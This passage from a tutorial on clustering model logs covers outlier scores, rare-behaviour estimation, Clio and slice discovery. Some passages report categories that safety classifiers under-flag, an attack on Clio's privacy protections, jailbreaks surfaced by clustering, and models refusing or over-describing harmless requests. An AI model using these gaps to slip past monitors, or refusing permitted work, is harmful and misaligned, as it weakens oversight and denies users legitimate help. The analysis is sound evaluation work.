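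GLOSH(x) = [λmax(C) − λ(x)] / λmax(C)

Here λ(x) is 1 divided by the core distance of x, which is the distance to its k-th neighbour. C is the cluster that x joins as the required density falls, and λmax(C) is the density at that cluster's densest member. The value 108 has a core distance of 6 and joins the tight group, whose densest members have a core distance of 1, so its score is (1 − 1/6) / 1, or 0.83. Scores run from 0 to just below 1.

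GLOSH gives an outlier score of 0.5 to the values at both ends of each group, although nothing is wrong with them. Similarly, hdbscan's *Outlier Detection*, a worked example, flags the top 10% of scores, including some points at the edge of a very dense cluster to which they plainly belong. A top-10% rule also labels a tenth of any dataset as outliers, even one that has none. It is safer to examine cases from the highest score down and stop when they become ordinary.

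Both scores depend on k. Breunig and colleagues advise using values of at least 10, computing the factor over a range of k and ranking cases by their highest score. Ghosh and colleagues planted outliers in a small artificial dataset and found that GLOSH scores fluctuated when k was low, so several planted outliers ranked below ordinary cases. When k was too high, outliers close to a group also began to rank below ordinary cases.

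The analyst should compute these scores on the original embeddings, not on a t-SNE map. The scores can still lose contrast when the embeddings have many dimensions. Breunig and colleagues found reasonable outliers, with factors of up to 7, in 64-dimensional descriptions of television images, but text embeddings often have several times as many dimensions.

### Masking

Outliers can hide one another, which statisticians call *masking*. *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, demonstrates this with 54 values whose three largest are 5.34, 5.42 and 6.01. A test for a single outlier divides the largest distance from the mean by the standard deviation. The result for 6.01 is 3.12, just under the 5% cut-off of 3.16, so the test finds no outliers. The other two extreme values have raised the mean and the standard deviation.

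The page's remedy is to remove the most extreme value, recalculate, and repeat until reaching a limit chosen beforehand, even if an early step finds no outlier. After 6.01 and 5.42 are removed, 5.34 has a score of 3.18, which is above the cut-off of 3.14. The number of outliers is the number of the last step at which the score exceeds its cut-off, which is three here. This test assumes roughly normal data, so it suits single measurements such as response length better than embeddings.

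Masking also affects local scores. If 109 and 110 are added to the earlier example, they become the two nearest neighbours of 108, and its local outlier factor falls from 3.67 to 0.88. With k = 3, 108, 109 and 110 each have a neighbour in the tight group and score 1.52, while every other value scores between 0.9 and 1.1. A score can therefore miss a small group of similar outliers unless k is at least as large as the group.

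### When 15 similar cases count as a group

*Outlier Detection Techniques* (Kriegel, Kröger and Zimek, 2009) points out that an algorithm will recognise many similar abnormal cases as a cluster and not as outliers. In HDBSCAN, the number of cases needed depends on the minimum cluster size. Suppose a log of chatbot requests contains 15 that are very similar to each other and far from the rest. HDBSCAN returns them as a cluster if the minimum is 10, but if it is 20, the algorithm treats them as cases dropping out of the data one by one and labels them as noise.

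If the model refuses 12 of 15 similar requests, the high refusal rate is easy to see when those requests have their own cluster, but hard to see in the average for 2,000 unassigned requests.

*A Dynamic Framework for Semantic Grouping of Common Data Elements* (2025) clusters standard data items used in health research. It used a minimum cluster size of 20, and several noteworthy items ended up as noise. Varying the minimum size is one way to catch such cases. *Clustering without clusters* tries minimum sizes from 0.25% to 12% of the data and records the number of clusters and the share of noise for each. In a log of 10,000 requests, that range would start at 25 and miss a group of 15, so an analyst interested in rare cases should start at 5 or 10.

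The amount of data matters as much as the setting. A kind of request that makes up one in 10,000 would appear about once in a log of 10,000 requests, where it can only be an outlier, and about 15 times in a log of 150,000.

The unassigned cases are also worth clustering again on their own, with a smaller minimum cluster size. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) did this with records of 1,343 civil engineering students in Argentina, of whom DBSCAN had labelled 356 (26.5%) as noise. Clustering those students revealed at least two well-separated minority groups. Discarding all 356 would have removed about a quarter of the students from a study meant to identify who needs support.

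This second clustering used k-means among other algorithms, so its result needs the same comparison with a null model as the first. The artificial data should go through both rounds of clustering, because the data left over from a first round are not a random sample.

### Finding out why a case is an outlier

An outlier may be a recording error, a member of a rare but real subpopulation, a new kind of case, or an artefact of the representation. Each explanation needs a different check and leads to a different hypothesis.

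| Explanation | What to look at | Hypothesis that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Recording error | The raw record, and others from the same source | The source produces faulty records, such as weights in pounds where the rest are in kilograms |
| Rare subpopulation | Similar cases in a larger collection, and the opinion of somebody who knows the field | The model behaves differently on this kind of case |
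| New kind of case | The dates of this case and any similar ones | The kind is becoming more common, and the model handles it worse than older kinds |
| Artefact of the representation | The case's position under another embedding or scaling | The embedding isolates such cases whatever their content |

Suppose the most isolated request in a chatbot log is a question in Faroese about fishing permits. The analyst first finds that the text in the raw record is complete, so a recording error is unlikely. The analyst then embeds an English translation. If the translation lands among other questions about permits, the language explains the isolation, and the outlier is partly an artefact. It still suggests a hypothesis unrelated to fishing, that the model gives worse answers in Faroese.

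If the translation is just as isolated, the subject is probably rare. The analyst can then search the previous year's logs for similar requests. A few in every month would suggest a small, steady subpopulation, while 14 requests, all made since a new permit system opened in March, would suggest a new kind of case.

Faulty records are worth reconsidering before the analyst sets them aside, because the deployed model may also receive truncated or garbled inputs. If it does, its behaviour on them is worth a separate hypothesis.

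People can usually find something odd about a case once they know that an algorithm has flagged it. A simple precaution is to mix 20 outliers with 20 ordinary cases and have somebody read all 40 without knowing which are which. If the reader can't tell them apart, the outliers are probably isolated because of how the data was represented.

A single outlier can show that a model can fail, but not how often it fails on similar cases. Before stating a hypothesis, the analyst should find more such cases or write variations. For the Faroese request, some variations could change only the subject and others only the language.

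### Confident errors that nobody anticipated

The cases a model gets wrong are not always outliers. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies errors that a model makes with high confidence. Its example is a classifier trained on photographs in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. The classifier learns to rely on colour, so it confidently labels a white dog as a cat, and a search for cases where the model is unsure would miss the error.

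Their method starts with the cases the model confidently assigned to one class. It divides them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and attaches a short description to each group. A person then supplies correct answers for a limited number of cases, which the algorithm selects. It picks one case from every group, then favours groups in which it has found many errors or checked few cases. It also accounts for the fact that a group can run out of errors, since no case is checked twice.

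Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on film reviews, subjective and objective statements about films, Amazon reviews, and 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. Confident errors were concentrated in some groups. The entropy of their distribution, which falls as they become more concentrated, was 32% to 37% lower than in random groups of the same sizes. On the photographs, the algorithm spent many of its checks on white chihuahuas and brown dogs and few on white cats, which the model had seen in training.

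They also tried choosing the cases furthest from the training data, as an outlier search would. This did worse than their own method, even though it used the training data and theirs didn't. This is probably because a white dog isn't an unusual animal, and its photograph resembles the others in most respects.

The evidence is limited because in three of the four collections the researchers created the blind spot by removing whole subgroups from the training data, which made the resulting errors likely to form groups. The fourth test, in which a model trained on reviews of electronics judged reviews of books, is closer to what happens in practice. Even so, the comparison is a good reason to check a few correct answers in every cluster, including dense and ordinary-looking ones, rather than checking only outliers.

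### Rare behaviour in recent evaluations

Work on language models confirms that errors are only partly clustered. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) learned short rules that recognise recurring mistakes. When the model Qwen-7B wrote code in a language used inside compilers, three rules caught 51.7% of its errors, and all 20 rules caught about 74%. The remaining quarter or so fit no learned pattern.

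In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for questions that language models get wrong and clustered the failures with HDBSCAN. The noise rate, the share of failures left unclustered, ranged from 31.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They treat a lower rate as better, which suits their aim of describing recurring failures, but a low rate isn't evidence that the unclustered failures are unimportant.

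Some behaviour is too rare to appear in a test. If a model does something dangerous on one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of missing it, but it will happen about 100 times a day in a service that handles a million daily requests. Even if a test of 1,000 requests finds no failures, it only rules out failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adds that most evaluations sample only one or a few answers to each request, so they can miss a harmful answer that the model gives only occasionally.

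*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each request produces a given behaviour. The highest probability found in a set of requests rises predictably as the set grows. The paper uses this pattern to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many requests as it tested.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. Its method, RareTrap, keeps the prompts that produce the most severe behaviour, generates variations that produce behaviour at least as severe, and repeats. It then multiplies the proportions kept at each stage by the proportion of the final set that reaches the level of interest. If two stages each keep 10% of the prompts, and 30% of the final set reaches that level, the estimated probability is 0.1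 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

RareTrap estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long outputs, using as few as 200 evaluations. Its prompts are artificial strings of tokens, however, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

These methods need a behaviour to measure, so they can't replace reading the outliers. An unusual case can suggest which behaviour to look for, and these methods can then estimate whether that behaviour is common enough to matter.

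### Privacy rules and small groups

Organisations that analyse personal data often suppress groups below a minimum size, because a description of a small group can identify somebody. A cluster labelled "Requests about a rare disease from a town of 3,000 people" may describe a single family. Clio, for example, drops clusters that are too small. But suppressing small groups can hide the rare subpopulations an analyst is looking for, including some harmful uses of a model that involve only a handful of people.

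If the rule requires 50 people per group, a group of 15 would disappear from the results even if the model failed on every one of its cases. Counting requests instead of people would not solve this, because 200 requests from one account still represent one person.

Collecting data for longer helps if the kind of case recurs. If it occurs in one user in 10,000, the analyst needs data from about 500,000 users to reach a threshold of 50. The analyst can also broaden the description, for example from one rare disease to all rare diseases, but this may mix cases the model handles well with cases it handles badly.

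Another option is to let a few authorised people read the small groups under strict access rules and share only a general hypothesis, which others can test on invented cases. This protects privacy better than publishing the groups, but someone still has to read private data. At the very least, a report should state how many cases the rule removed and how the model behaved on them overall, so that readers don't assume the removed groups never existed.

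## Turning groups into hypotheses about the model

By this stage the analyst has clusters, a one-line description of each and a list of outliers, but hasn't yet looked at how the model behaves on them. The analyst still has to find where that behaviour differs, work out what the affected cases have in common, and write down a testable hypothesis.

In an invented example, a chatbot's log contains 10,000 requests, all in English or Spanish, and the model refused 400 of them. An algorithm divided the requests into four clusters and left 200 unassigned.

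### Measuring behaviour with an interval

| Group | Refused | Rate | 95% interval | Adjusted residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 6,000 | 120 | 2% | 1.7% to 2.4% | −12.5 |
| Cluster of 2,500 | 100 | 4% | 3.3% to 4.8% | 0 |
| Cluster of 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 4.7% to 7.6% | 3.4 |
| Cluster of 300 | 96 | 32% | 27.0% to 37.5% | 25.1 |
| 200 unassigned | 24 | 12% | 8.2% to 17.2% | 5.8 |

A refusal rate needs an interval because another month's requests would give a slightly different rate. The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals:

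(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler formula p ± z√[p(1 − p)/n] works badly for small clusters and rare behaviour. For 2 refusals in 20 requests, it gives −3% to 23%, which includes impossible negative rates, while the Wilson interval is 3% to 30%. Both formulas assume that the requests are independent. If one user sent the same question 40 times, the real uncertainty is larger than either formula gives, so it helps to count users as well as requests.

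The last column compares each group with the rest of the log. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used this measure to study how Claude's behaviour varies between tasks:

adjusted residual = (O − E) / √[E(1 − r)(1 − c)]

O is the number of refusals in the group, and E is the number expected if refusals were unrelated to the grouping. The group's share of all requests is r, and the share of all requests refused is c. The cluster of 300 would have 12 refusals if it matched the overall rate of 4%. It has 96, so its residual is 84 / √(12 × 0.97 × 0.96), or 25.1.

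If refusals were unrelated to the grouping, about 95% of residuals would lie between −1.96 and 1.96. With many groups, some residuals will fall outside that range by chance, so Huang and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. This raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.58 for five groups and to about 4.06 for 1,000 clusters.

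They also used residuals to compare the strength of different associations, which is more doubtful. Residuals grow with the amount of data, so a log ten times as large with the same refusal rates would have residuals about three times as large. In the table, the cluster of 6,000 has a more extreme residual than the unassigned requests, even though its refusal rate is 2 points from the average and theirs is 8. The rates and their intervals are better for deciding what to investigate first.

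Refusals are easy to count, but a log rarely records whether an answer was correct. To estimate how often answers are poor, the analyst can draw a random sample from each group and have people judge the answers without knowing which group they came from. Suppose reviewers judge 60 answers from each of the five groups and find 3, 3, 6, 18 and 9 poor ones, in the order of the table. That is 39 out of 300, or 13%, but the small groups are heavily over-represented in the sample. Weighting each group's rate by its size gives an estimate of 6.5% for the whole log.

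The sample has to be random, because the most central members of a cluster may be easier than the rest. It also has to be large enough to answer the question. Finding no poor answers among 60 is still consistent with a true rate of poor answers of almost 5%.

### Reading and describing a cluster

The cluster of 300 is the obvious one to read. The analyst should look at three kinds of member, about 20 of each:

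- *Central members*, with the smallest average distance to the others, show the cluster's main theme. Here they ask about bleach, ammonia and drain cleaner.
- *Borderline members*, with silhouettes near zero, show where the theme ends. Here they include questions about pool chlorine and rusty pans.
- *Random members* show what is typical. They are the only ones that can be used to estimate what share of the cluster has some property.

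Of the 20 random members, 16 are in Spanish. The analyst then checks the language of every request in the log and finds that 240 of the 300 in the cluster are in Spanish, compared with 500 of the other 9,700.

A useful description also has to exclude nearby requests outside the cluster. If those requests are about laundry and vacuuming, "questions about cleaning" is too broad because it covers them as well. A better description would be "questions about using, mixing or storing household chemicals", which covers only the cluster.

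*Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024) offers two measures of this. *Coverage* is the share of the cluster's members that fit the description. *Separation error* is the share of cases fitting the description that lie outside the cluster. In one example, a description based on age and education fits 370 members of a cluster and 20 other people. Its coverage is 99% and its separation error is 20 / 390, or 5%. If "questions about cleaning" fitted 290 of the 300 requests here and 870 elsewhere, its coverage would be 97% but its separation error would be 75%.

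### Why neither language nor topic explains the refusals

The analyst now has two candidate explanations, Spanish and household chemicals, and can separate them by counting refusals for each combination.

| | Household chemicals | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 90 of 240 (37.5%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| English | 6 of 60 (10.0%) | 284 of 9,200 (3.1%) |

The model refused 90 of the 240 Spanish questions about chemicals, more than either the language or the topic alone would explain. It refused only 4% of Spanish requests about other subjects, and at that rate it would have refused about 10 of the 240. Its 10% refusal rate for English questions about chemicals would give 24 refusals.

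The two effects combined don't explain the refusals either. The topic multiplies the English refusal rate by about 3.2. Applying the same factor to the ordinary Spanish rate of 4% gives 13%, or 31 refusals. The comparison rests on only 60 English questions, whose true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%, but even at 20% we would expect only about 62 refusals. Something about the combination of Spanish and household chemicals seems to matter.

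Most of the excess refusals, both in Spanish and in the cluster, come from the same 240 requests. An analyst who compared only the two languages would have found refusal rates of 14.9% for Spanish and 3.1% for English, and might have concluded that the model treats Spanish speakers badly in general. An analyst who looked only at the cluster might have concluded that the model is too cautious about chemicals in general.

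### Listing rival causes

Before looking for a cause, the analyst should read the refusals. A program that detects refusals by searching for certain phrases could count a Spanish safety warning as a refusal. If all 96 are genuine, at least three explanations remain, and each predicts something different.

| Possible cause | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| The Spanish requests are more dangerous | Reviewers who read every request in English, without knowing its original language, judge more of the Spanish ones dangerous. Equally dangerous requests have similar refusal rates. |
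| The model's safety training included few harmless Spanish questions about chemicals | The wording of the refusals varies. Other subjects that sound risky, such as medicines, show a similar gap between the languages. |
| A separate filter blocks certain Spanish words | The refusals use one standard message and involve a few words, such as *lejía* (bleach). Rephrasing the request without the word, or switching off the filter, ends most of them. |

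The easiest explanation to check is that the Spanish questions are more often dangerous. Suppose the model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 2% of harmless ones in either language. Refusal rates of 37.5% in Spanish and 10% in English would then require about 40% of the Spanish questions and 9% of the English ones to be dangerous. Fifty questions in each language would include about 20 dangerous ones in Spanish and 4 or 5 in English, a difference reviewers would very probably notice.

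The low refusal rate for other Spanish requests doesn't rule out sparse training data, since most of those 500 requests may be about recipes and homework. The causes could also combine. For example, the Spanish questions might be somewhat more dangerous, and a filter might also block harmless ones.

The analyst can already state a behavioural hypothesis without settling the cause: *the model refuses questions about household chemicals more often in Spanish than it refuses the same questions in English*. Because the hypothesis compares the same questions, it would be false if the model refused the Spanish requests more often only because they were more dangerous. The natural test is to give the model new questions, each in both languages.

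In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for unexpected pairs of concepts in 10,000 of the examples used to train Tulu-3, a language model. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that translate a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, most of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Prompts with mathematics, lists or mathematical notation tended to occur with responses containing "hope". When the researchers read the examples, they found that many responses to mathematical problems included "I hope it is correct".

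The prompts that went with this phrase had five features in common, any of which might have been the trigger. For example, they often had several parts and told a story about a character. Jiang and colleagues therefore wrote new prompts that varied the features separately. Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase for problems that had several parts and a character, and this partly carried over to programming questions. It used the phrase less for single-part questions without a character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model without this training, never used it. The programming questions showed that mathematics was at most part of the trigger, although reading the training examples would have suggested that it was the trigger.

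### Descriptions written by language models

A person can describe five clusters by hand but not several thousand, so many systems give a language model examples from each cluster and have it write a title and summary. For each cluster, Clio gives the model summaries of 50 random conversations from the cluster and of the 50 conversations outside it that are closest to its centre. The model has to write a name of at most ten words that distinguishes the first set from the second. Including the outside conversations discourages descriptions like "questions about cleaning", which would fit them too.

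A language model's description of a cluster depends on what the model is shown. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) found that a cluster's key terms helped most, followed by the titles of representative papers. The titles of highly cited papers were less reliable, because such papers are often not typical of their cluster. For tables of numbers, summary statistics may work better than sample rows. In one example from *LangLasso* (2026), using data from a bank's marketing campaign, a model given statistics described a cluster accurately, while a model given a sample of rows described it vaguely.

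A description can read well and still misrepresent its cluster. One test is whether someone can sort the cases into the right clusters using only the descriptions. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) used this test with 64 clusters. For each one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a title, a description and rules for what to include and exclude. A language model then matched new texts to these descriptions, and it chose the right one 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

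Jiang and colleagues calculated the same kind of score for each cluster separately, which is more useful to an analyst. In one set of answers to mathematical problems, the description "math problems about counting quantities of objects" recovered 98% of its cluster's members, while "Math word problems involving time, distance, and speed" recovered only 42%. A low score can mean that the description is poor or that the cluster has no clear theme. Reading a few misplaced cases usually shows which.

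A description can also score highly while omitting the property that affects the model. In the invented example, "questions about household chemicals" would probably recover nearly all of the 300 requests, but it leaves out their language, which matters a great deal for refusals. This can happen because the score measures only how well the description identifies the cluster.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, developed a measure for descriptions of how two collections of text differ:

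V(h) = average of T(h, x) over collection A − average of T(h, x) over collection B

Here h is a description, such as "mentions lack of legroom", and T(h, x) is how certain people are, from 0 to 1, that h is true of text x. If the description fits 30% of one airline's reviews and 14% of another's, V is 0.16. The same formula works for comparing a cluster with its neighbours. Their system wrote descriptions using half of each collection, and people judged them on texts from the other half.

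Human judgement is expensive, so the system also used a language model to estimate V. Across 13 differences that people had confirmed, the model's estimates had a rank correlation of 71% with the human ones, but they were too high. For legroom, the model estimated 0.38 and people estimated 0.16. The model also overstated three of the other four differences reported in detail by a factor of two or more. Part of the gap may arise because the model scored the same texts that were used to generate the descriptions. Newer models are probably better judges, but an analyst should still compare a sample of their judgements with a person's.

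One mistake language models tend to make when describing groups is to be too general. Lam and colleagues, who built the tool that writes an explicit criterion for each group, found that asking GPT-4 directly produced broad labels. For example, it might label a set of posts "feminist-related" when all of them were by men criticising feminism. A behavioural hypothesis based on the broad label would cover many posts that the model being studied handles normally.

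Models also report what they are asked to find, whether or not it is there. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if Claude is asked for a criticism of every conversation, it will supply one however small the problem. Its example is inferring that users dislike running because they asked for book recommendations. The remedy is to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to select the relevant conversations before clustering.

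Descriptions can also be harsher than the typical cluster member deserves. Ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats may become "overconfidence". Anthropic attributes this partly to Claude's tendencies and partly to Clio's prompts, which are designed to make harmful behaviour stand out. This emphasis is reasonable when the aim is to find every possible problem, but it makes the label a poor guide to how common the problem is. An analyst who sees a cluster called "uncritical sycophancy" should read 20 random members before repeating the phrase.

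Even an accurate description doesn't identify a cause. Zhong and colleagues found that women's accounts of happy moments mentioned children or family more often than men's. They pointed out that women might mention people in general more often, in which case family would have no special role.

### How Clio works

Clio is the best-documented system that combines these steps on real conversations. Tamkin and colleagues call each recorded attribute of a conversation a *facet*. Some facets are counts, such as the number of turns. For others, a language model answers a question about the conversation, such as what the user wanted, which language they used, or how concerning the exchange was on a scale from 1 to 5.

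The steps described earlier, from summaries to named clusters and a hierarchy, use only one facet, usually the user's request, so the other facets, such as language or concern score, can be used to compare the clusters. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a continuum, with the clusters as neighbourhoods within it rather than natural types, and found k-means good at picking out these neighbourhoods.

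The 94% accuracy on artificial conversations is the share that Clio put under the right heading when the researchers gave it the 20 correct headings. Accuracy was at least 92% in each of the 15 languages, but fell to 84% on a second artificial collection about harmful subjects. The researchers suggest that this was partly because Claude is evasive about such subjects, both when writing the test conversations and when analysing them.

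When Clio generated its own headings, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered troubleshooting technology. People checked 5,904 real assignments to clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations didn't clearly belong in their cluster. These checks concerned what users asked for, so they don't show that Clio can correctly identify how a model behaved or how a user felt, and Anthropic now advises against citing them for that purpose.

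### Privacy protections

Most analysts who use Clio never see a conversation. The first language model leaves private details out of its summaries. Clio then drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that describes the clusters is also instructed to omit private information, and a final check removes any description that still contains it.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor had been right 98% of the time on examples with known answers.

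Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA*, through tests on a local copy of the system, that the protections do not guarantee privacy. In a separate audit in 2026, privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from cluster descriptions that Anthropic was about to publish, and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, after which Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users.

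Searches for misuse omit the size thresholds and the final check, because a small group of accounts may be what the safety team is looking for. A few authorised staff can trace those results to individual accounts.

### Differences between languages

Tamkin and colleagues compared languages by dividing each language's share of a cluster by its share of all conversations. In the invented log, Spanish makes up 80% of the household-chemicals cluster and 7.4% of all requests, a ratio of about 11.

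In a sample of about 2.3 million real conversations from October and November 2024, Japanese and Chinese speakers were more likely than average to discuss care for elderly people. Explanations of economic theories and work on anime and manga were also more common in languages other than English.

These are differences in what people ask, not in how the model responds, but they affect any comparison of responses. If Japanese speakers ask more about elder care, and the model adds medical warnings to most answers on that topic, Japanese conversations will contain more warnings even if the model responds the same way in every language. The solution, as with household chemicals, is to compare languages within each topic.

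### Finding errors in safety classifiers

Anthropic runs classifiers, separate from Clio, that flag conversations likely to break its rules. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for the classifiers' mistakes in a random sample of 500,000 conversations. A model gave each conversation a concern score, and they compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

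The informative clusters were those where the concern score and the classifiers' flags disagreed. A low score with many flags suggests that the classifiers are flagging harmless conversations, while a high score with few flags suggests that they are missing harmful ones.

| Probably flagged wrongly | Probably missed too often |
|---|---|
| Job seekers asking for help with their own CVs | Translations of sexually explicit text |
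| Programming questions about security or networks | Requests for uncensored novels with extreme sex and violence (60% flagged) |
| Combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons* characters | Unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes (31% flagged) |

Several of these groups suggest a cause. CVs are full of personal details, and so are requests to track somebody down, which the rules prohibit. The classifiers may have learned to react to personal details. If so, they should flag a CV less often without its name and address, and also flag other harmless documents that contain such details.

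The comparison assumes that the concern score is correct, but that score also comes from a language model. People who scored 200 conversations ranked them similarly to the model, with a correlation of 0.84. That is good enough for choosing which clusters to read first, though in any particular cluster the error could be in the concern score. The Dungeons & Dragons cluster is convincing because readers can tell without the score that discussing a paladin's armour class is harmless.

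Clusters can also guide fixes to a model without exposing anyone's messages. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic staff explaining how they reduced needless refusals. They took topics from the clusters, hired people to write new examples on those topics, and generated others artificially, so the model never trained on the original conversations.

### Later uses in 2025 and 2026

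In *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues applied Clio's method to Claude's own behaviour. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement, not just facts. Claude listed the values that each response expressed, such as "transparency" or "professionalism". This produced 3,307 distinct values, which they grouped into 266 clusters and then five broad categories.

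Some values appeared disproportionately in particular tasks, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of the conversations, mostly when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules. Some rare and undesirable values also led the researchers to possible *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

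Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the extracted values, so the descriptions of individual conversations seem sound. The reasons for the differences are less certain. Claude may bring up healthy boundaries because of how it approaches relationships, or because people who ask for relationship advice often describe someone overstepping a boundary. One could tell these explanations apart by asking Claude for advice on relationship problems that don't involve boundaries and checking whether it still brings them up.

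Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which outside researchers designed their own studies using Clio, which Anthropic renamed "Anthropic Insights" in August 2026. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves.

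The Oxford team's early results include a pattern similar to the refusal example. People tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. Claude's responses may have provoked the pushback, or users may have already been argumentative and led Claude to refuse or disagree. The order of messages would help separate these explanations, but totals for whole conversations don't show it.

The trial also showed that the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The outside teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers against the originals. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations, which include less casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had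 produced misleading descriptions. The outside teams could not have discovered this from the results because they received only descriptions and counts.

Anthropic now recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using clusters only to understand what each category contains. Two runs on the same data give different clusters, and about 10% of conversations cover several topics but still go into one cluster. The advice also makes sense for the refusal example. Once the analyst knows that household chemicals and Spanish matter, it is better to label every request for each property than to rely on cluster boundaries.

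Anthropic has also used the clusters to design tests. According to an online guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in 2026, the company looked for clusters of conversations in which earlier models had expressed positive, negative or neutral emotion. It used these as starting points for simulated conversations to assess the new model's welfare. Clusters of real use informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of which tasks the model prefers.

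## Grouping cases by how the model fails

In the refusal example, the algorithm grouped requests by their content, and the analyst counted refusals afterwards. This worked because most of the affected requests shared a cluster. It works less well when requests with the property that causes the failures are spread across many clusters.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 4% of daytime photographs and 60% of night-time ones, and night-time photographs make up 5% of the data. Clustering on an embedding that mostly reflects subject matter gives clusters of dogs, cars and buildings, each with about 5% night-time photographs. Every cluster then has an error rate of about 6.8%, so none stands out. But 44% of the errors are on night-time photographs, so somebody who looked only at the errors would probably notice that many of the photographs were dark.

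*Slice discovery* methods exploit this by letting the model's errors influence which cases go together.

### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues, who built Domino, define the problem for a trained classifier and a set of cases with known correct answers. The data contain hidden slices that a specialist would recognise, such as collapsed lungs without a chest drain. The model underperforms on a slice if

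average score inside the slice < average score outside it − ε,

where ε is the smallest gap that matters for the application. In their experiments the score was accuracy and ε was 10 percentage points.

A slice discovery method takes the classifier and the cases and returns several *slicing functions*. Each function ψ looks at a case and its correct answer, and gives 1 if the case belongs to its group and 0 if it doesn't. The method succeeds if, for every hidden slice, at least one function satisfies

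P(case is in the slice | ψ = 1) > β,

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1.

This standard is lenient because the returned group has to come mostly from the slice but doesn't have to contain most of it. A group of ten night-time photographs would pass even if the data held 500. A slicing function also needs the correct answer for each case, so it can't predict which new cases the model will get wrong. To make that prediction, somebody has to describe what the group's members have in common.

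### How Domino forms and describes slices

Domino dates from 2022, and its three steps still show clearly how errors can enter a clustering.

The first step embeds the images with a network trained on pairs of images and texts, so that an image's embedding is close to that of a sentence describing it. For ordinary photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues used CLIP, which was trained on 400 million such pairs. CLIP probably represents X-rays poorly, so for chest X-rays they trained networks on the images and their radiologists' reports.

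The second step forms the groups. A simple approach would be to add the model's loss on each case to the embedding as one more number, and then cluster as usual. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often failed, probably because the hundreds of other numbers drown out the loss, much as income drowned out age in the unstandardised data. They extended the Gaussian mixture model instead. Their version maximises

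Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ × N(zᵢ; mₖ, Sₖ) × [pₖ(yᵢ) × qₖ(ŷᵢ)]^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of case i, yᵢ is its correct answer and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. In group k, pₖ is the share of cases with a given correct answer, and qₖ is the share for which the model predicts a given answer. The other symbols mean the same as in an ordinary mixture.

The weight γ sets how much the answers and predictions count compared with the embedding. Suppose the model predicts "bird" for a photograph of an empty sky. The photograph's embedding fits group A 100 times better than group B, but the model predicts "bird" for only 10% of group A and for 90% of group B. If the groups are otherwise alike, a small γ favours group A and a large enough γ favours group B.

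| γ | Preferred group | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 100 to 1 |
| 1 | A | 11 to 1 |
| 10 | B | 35 million to 1 |

Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. This is less extreme than it looks, because they first reduce large embeddings to 128 numbers, and densities over 128 numbers can easily differ by factors of millions. Raising γ favours groups with more errors, but their members may have little else in common. They advise users to lower γ when the groups seem incoherent and to raise it when the model does well on the groups. This is sensible for exploration, but each adjustment gives users another chance to find a striking group by luck.

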